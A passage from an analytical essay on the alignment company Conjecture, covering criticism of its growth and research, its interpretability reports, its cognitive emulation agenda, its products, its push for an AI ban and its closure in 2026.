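The critics thought Conjecture had grown too quickly. They counted at least 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of whom had joined in 2022, before the company had produced anything they considered insightful or promising. They contrasted this with the usual advice to startups to stay small until they have a product people want. An alignment company still looking for a research direction will probably have to change course, and this gets harder with size because managers have more to manage and people defend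 their own projects. Alignment also gives weaker feedback than a market, so a large team might take longer to notice that it is on the wrong track. The critics advised Conjecture to pause junior hiring until it had a direction that it and others were excited about.

The retrospective supports this criticism. Conjecture counted its growth as a strength in the same post where it admitted weak results, and it did not explain why hiring more people would improve them.

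But the figure of 22 overstates how many people worked on research. The critics themselves estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Marius Hobbhahn, an alignment researcher who defended the company in the comments, understood that only about eight people had been involved in the public research. The critics had described the three-person theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as an order of magnitude smaller than Conjecture. Conjecture's full staff was about seven times the size of that team, but the group Hobbhahn counted was less than three times its size. Other readers thought Conjecture needed more staff because its new agenda would take a lot of engineering.

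### Conjecture's reply

The critics had sent Conjecture a draft and printed its reply in full. The company called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not", and declined to respond point by point. It objected to inaccuracies and to "critiques of outdated strategies", and asked the critics to rewrite the piece as questions and answers. It also said most of the content came from private discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder, and about 15 people who made grants on its behalf. The critics answered that more than 90% of the piece rested on public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already acknowledged this publicly, linking to the retrospective.

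The complaint about outdated strategies is partly fair, since Conjecture had moved to a new agenda, cognitive emulation, by then. The critics replied that an organisation's record is one of the best predictors of its future impact, and that little public information was available about the new work.

The retrospective is less convincing as a reply to the critics. In November the company had judged itself by its effect on the chance of catastrophe, a standard that almost any lab would have failed. The critics were asking whether the work was as good as an ordinary machine-learning paper. In the first version of their critique, they thought that all of it combined would at best reach the level of a workshop paper, which is a low bar. Because a lab could do excellent work and still have no effect on the chance of catastrophe, admitting failure by that standard does not answer the critics' charge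 about quality.

LessWrong readers rated Conjecture's retrospective much higher than Omega's critique of the company. The retrospective has 180 points there from 110 votes. Shortly after the critique came out, a commenter counted 24 points from 105 votes for it on LessWrong, though it had 154 from 136 on the EA Forum. The comparison is imperfect because votes also reflect tone, and the critics had advised people not to work at Conjecture. Omega's non-technical author wrote afterwards that the reception was a lot more critical than expected, that the post was "both too short and too long", and that it was sad that Conjecture had not engaged more.

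### Whether early results are a fair test

Hobbhahn said he had no stake in defending Conjecture and had criticisms of his own. As he understood it, the company had worked since the polytope project in sprints of about two weeks, writing up preliminary results and moving on if they weren't promising enough. Most of the posts carried warnings to that effect, so he thought it unfair to hold them to the standard of a conference paper. He also thought sharing unfinished work was good for the field, because others can criticise it earlier.

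More broadly, he argued that critics who attack a lab doing "hits-based" research for its early output will push everyone towards small, safe projects. Most projects in this kind of research fail, and a rare success is supposed to make up for the rest. In his words, "the entire point is that you don't find a lot until you hit".

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked how anyone was then supposed to make funding decisions. Anyone can claim to be pursuing hits, he argued, so a funder needs specific reasons to expect one from this team. Shah thought Hobbhahn should give those reasons instead of objecting that the critics had looked at the output.

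Suppose a good team has a 3% chance of a hit in each two-week sprint and a poor team has a 0.5% chance. After a year of 26 sprints, the good team will still have no hits 45% of the time (0.97²⁶ ≈ 0.45), and the poor team 88% of the time (0.995²⁶ ≈ 0.88). A year without a hit is therefore only about twice as likely for a poor team as for a good one. That makes early failure weak evidence, as Hobbhahn said, so a funder has to find most of the evidence elsewhere, as Shah said.

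Hobbhahn thought funders should judge the process that produces the results, and that Conjecture had "respond[ed] reasonably to their early results by iterating faster". On this view, the retrospective counts in the company's favour because it records a team noticing a problem and changing its methods. He added that the sparse autoencoder work and another short interpretability project had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. The projects were less influential than the best work from other labs, but he estimated that they took about three people two weeks. Shah welcomed this as the kind of case he had wanted to see.

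The critics were glad to hear about the independent researchers, but they replied that the cost of a success has to include the cost of all the failures. They thought that $10 million and a team of about twenty was a lot to spend on speculation, and that ARC deserved more patience because its founder, Paul Christiano, already had important results. They also said they would have been excited by rigorous negative results that kept other people from pursuing dead ends. This is probably their best answer to Hobbhahn. If most projects are going to fail, much of the value lies in what people learn from the failures, and they learn little if they can't tell whether the idea was bad or the test was careless.

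The discussion changed some minds. Hobbhahn had argued that advising people against a workplace takes much stronger evidence than recommending one, but Shah persuaded him that both should require the same strength of evidence. The critics had advised people not to work at Conjecture, and they softened this to advising people to generally prefer most other AI safety organisations.

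## What Conjecture did after the retrospective

Conjecture kept its promise to publish faster, but only for about three months. The list of articles on its website has 14 entries from the launch in April 2022 up to the retrospective, or fewer than two a month. It has 17 from the following day to 25 February 2023, or nearly six a month, and only six for the rest of 2023. The list is probably incomplete, so these rates are rough, but the rise and fall are too large to be explained by missing entries.

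### The short reports

The first interpretability result came out on 28 November, five days after the retrospective. A trained language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that transform its internal activity from one step to the next. Any such matrix W can be rewritten using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction the matrix reads from, the matching column of U is the direction it writes to, and the corresponding number in S is the strength of the connection. The team looked up which vocabulary words these directions corresponded to in GPT models and found clusters of related words, which suggested that the models' weights were organised around meanings people can recognise. The method needs only the weights, so it doesn't require running text through the model.

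A post on LayerNorm followed three days later. LayerNorm is a step that language models apply many times, which takes a list of activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Engineers had introduced it to stabilise training, and interpretability researchers often overlooked it. The post argued that existing theories, including Conjecture's own polytope account, were unhelpful or even harmful for understanding this step. The polytope account assumes that the network is a fixed multiplication plus a constant within each region. LayerNorm breaks this assumption because it divides by a number that depends on the input. This is a technical reason to doubt that polytopes suit language models. Leahy and colleagues had given no such reason eight days earlier, when they called the practical utility of polytopes negligible.

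Some of the output was as rough as the company had warned. Nicholas Kees and janus offered *Searching for Search* as a loose collection of "thoughts and confusions", and hoped to make other people confused enough to help.

The sparse autoencoder report of 13 December, on separating a network's overlapping features, had much more influence than the others. After the two follow-up projects of 2023, larger labs took up the method. In May 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Finding a concept inside a model and adjusting it by hand is an affordance in the retrospective's sense, and the work on polytopes never led to a comparable one.

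In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had welcomed the retrospective, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team gave the method lower priority. By 2025, sparse autoencoders were a standard tool for exploring what a model represents, but it was doubtful whether they helped much when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

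The retrospective probably caused little of this. The team was already turning several results into posts when Leahy and colleagues promised them. Conjecture's new willingness to publish less polished work may have mattered more, since a company afraid of embarrassing itself might have held back the autoencoder report until the language-model results were clear.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture had also promised a plan to connect interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. On 25 February 2023, Leahy and Alfour published *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*, which Conjecture presented as its new primary research direction. The aim was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose abilities and limits people could describe in advance, even if nobody had worked out how to give them good goals.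 The founders thought this was far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

*Conjecture: 2 Years*, published a year later, gives the clearest short description of the method. Leahy wrote that the company broke cognitive tasks into basic building blocks. It then used specially generated training data, among other methods, to combine language models with ordinary software into a system that could perform each block "with perfect accuracy". Larger tasks would be chains of these blocks. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but given ten simple tasks in order, it would complete all ten every time.

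The demand for perfect accuracy makes sense because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete a hundred steps 99% of the time, it needs about 99.99% accuracy on each one. Language models are far less reliable than that on open-ended work, so the approach depends on finding blocks that are small enough to perfect but can still be combined into something useful.

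It is far from clear that such blocks exist for the kind of thinking that matters most. Checking whether two dates on a form match is easy to isolate, but deciding which of two scientific hypotheses deserves another year of work is much harder to isolate, and people who are good at it often can't explain how they do it. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, which Alfour co-wrote and Conjecture published eight days before the proposal, discussed how political values interfere with people's willingness to accept evidence. A faithful copy of human reasoning would presumably have the same fault, so the company needed a version without such faults, and nobody has a specification for that.

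*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* compared the proposal to process-based supervision, in which people check how an AI reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. It called the project extremely ambitious and said it would take huge amounts of effort and talent, but found it hard to evaluate because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. It suggested showing the plan to a small group of trusted alignment researchers, which the policy's category of private projects would have allowed. Marius Hobbhahn, who defended the company against much of the critique, also doubted that cognitive emulation was the most effective thing it could be doing.

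The company delivered a single agenda, but not clearly the one it had described in November. The new agenda built on language models and the tools around them. Interpretability had a much less obvious place in it, and Conjecture's list has only one more interpretability post from its own researchers, in May 2023. Epistemology work continued in some form. In July 2023 the company published *Levels of Pluralism*, an essay on when a field should concentrate its research on one approach, as Conjecture itself had just done.

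This agenda did not come out of the retrospective either. Leahy dated the first ideas to late summer 2022, when the company was still finishing the polytope paper, and wrote that things were becoming clearer by late 2022 or early 2023. The critics date the new direction to November. Conjecture was therefore already partway to a new agenda when it published the retrospective. Yet the retrospective mentioned only a plan to join up the old strands, and gave limited funding as the reason to focus. The new idea may have been too vague to announce, or the company may have been keeping it secret. Readers who offered feedback in November were commenting on a strategy that Conjecture was about to replace.

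### Departures

The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, followed after Conjecture changed its agenda. By June 2023, Conjecture had lost the people who wrote its best-known essay and the lead author of what became its most influential experiment.

It is unclear whether the retrospective led to the first departure, janus's. Leahy and colleagues had just written that the company overinvested in Simulators, but janus was still a co-author of a Conjecture post five days later, and the critics give no exact date or reason for the departure. The later departures are easier to understand, because researchers who joined to do interpretability had an obvious reason to leave once the company's main project was something else, though this explanation is also inferred from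 timing.

The company also stopped growing. Leahy said in February 2024 that it had 20 staff, slightly below the critics' count of June 2023. The critics believed that growth had slowed mainly because Conjecture could not raise enough money for its expansion plans. This suggests that a lack of funding limited growth, as their advice to pause junior hiring was meant to do.

### Verbalize and the business customers

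Conjecture had planned to build many demos and see which ones people liked. The product it released to the public, in early 2023, was Verbalize, an automatic transcription service for consumers. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* judged it easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, although the critics knew of no detailed comparison. Several competitors already sold similar services. The critics did not think Verbalize had succeeded commercially by June, though it had been out for only a few months.

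They worried more that if a Conjecture product did well, a rival could copy it and build the copy on a stronger model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train its own cutting-edge model, which would add to the AI race, or rent one and pay a company it considered dangerous. A transcription tool is a fairly harmless way to earn money, but for the same reason it is hard to see how it could have paid for ambitious alignment research.

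In 2022 Conjecture had wanted a separately branded product arm that took nothing away from research, but by February 2024 its research and product were the same thing. The product was now cognitive emulation, which Leahy called "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He wrote that the company was working with its first enterprise customers and wanted a few more that needed very reliable AI.

This has an advantage, because engineers no longer have to choose between the two. The drawback is that customers pay for reliability on tasks such as processing documents, where a person can check the result, whereas Conjecture had set out to control systems that might be more capable than the people checking them. Success with such tasks is encouraging for that goal, but a company under commercial pressure could easily spend years on the tasks alone. Leahy named no customers and gave no revenue figures,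 so outsiders could not tell how far the business had got.

The company had also promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for its products. Leahy listed "state of the art language models" among its achievements, which, taken literally, is compatible with that promise. There was no public evidence to check either statement against.

### From debates to a ban

Conjecture's change of mind about coordination lasted the longest. On 11 December 2022, Alfour debated alignment with ARC's Paul Christiano on the messaging service Slack. The debate was one of a series of discussions between Conjecture and people from other organisations, and the company published a summary and transcript. Conjecture's website dates the publication to February 2024, but the anonymous critics had already praised the debate in June 2023, so the year is probably wrong.

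A transcript lets outsiders judge the arguments for themselves, which is useful even if neither side changes its mind. But the format excludes people who will only speak frankly in private, and Conjecture told its critics that it had sometimes declined private debates with people who did not want to be on the record.

There is little sign that the debates brought the organisations closer. By June 2023 Conjecture was referring to the debates as a past project, and in its reply to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* it claimed that ARC's testing had helped make GPT-4 look safer than it was. By then the company was already arguing for a ban on superintelligence. In July it published advice for the British government's new £100 million AI taskforce. In October it proposed MAGIC, an international institution that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, while its member states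 enforced a moratorium on everyone else.

That is very different coordination from swapping feedback with friendly labs, and the retrospective had not foreshadowed it. The obvious alternative cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT one week after the retrospective and GPT-4 the following March, after which politicians who had never thought about AI risk suddenly wanted to hear about it. Conjecture would quite possibly have turned to governments in 2023 whatever it had written in November 2022.

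### Two years on

In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, published on 15 February 2024, Leahy again admitted that most of what the company had tried, including interpretability and simulators, had not worked. He wrote that after "many months of dead ends, we've found something", and that he had "never been so certain" of a path forward.

The admission resembles the one from 2022, but he didn't assess each project or explain why each dead end had failed. He did list many activities, including running and breaking supercomputers, advising world leaders, appearing on television and hosting a conference in Japan. In 2022, Leahy and colleagues had warned that it is easy to measure progress by effort.

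Conjecture had also chosen an easier goal. In the retrospective, the company said it aimed to solve alignment. Leahy now wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment and that Conjecture was working on control, meaning systems that do exactly what people tell them to do and nothing more. He acknowledged that this was a subproblem. Narrowing the goal may well have been wise, but it means that the optimism of 2024 can't be compared directly with the failing grade of 2022.

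The claim about ten tasks in a row is at least the kind of affordance the company used to ask for, and anyone with access to the system could have tested it. Leahy offered no experiment, error rate or demonstration. The post was an anniversary message that also advertised for business partners, so readers shouldn't expect a research report. Still, the company gave the public much less to check when it believed it was succeeding than when it had explained, in some detail, how it was failing.

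### The end of the company

On 2 December 2024, Conjecture published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, an overview of its approach and the "build path towards a good future". Conjecture now called the approach cognitive software instead of cognitive emulation, which fits a company that was selling to businesses.

In March 2026, Leahy announced in a new retrospective on his personal newsletter that Conjecture was ending. He was joining ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, as its US director, and Modern CTO Podcast's *Episode 960* introduces him in that role. It is unclear from public sources exactly what day he stepped down or what remains of the company. An undated page on Conjecture's website describes a team dedicated to building language models and cognitive emulation, but the page could easily predate the announcement.

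The closure counts against the certainty Leahy expressed in 2024, but it doesn't prove that cognitive emulation was a bad idea, since a company can run out of money or time with a good one. His new employer, ControlAI, takes a different approach, arguing in *Superintelligent AI* that the way to prevent human extinction is to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Leahy and his co-founders had doubted that coordination could achieve much when they started Conjecture in 2022.
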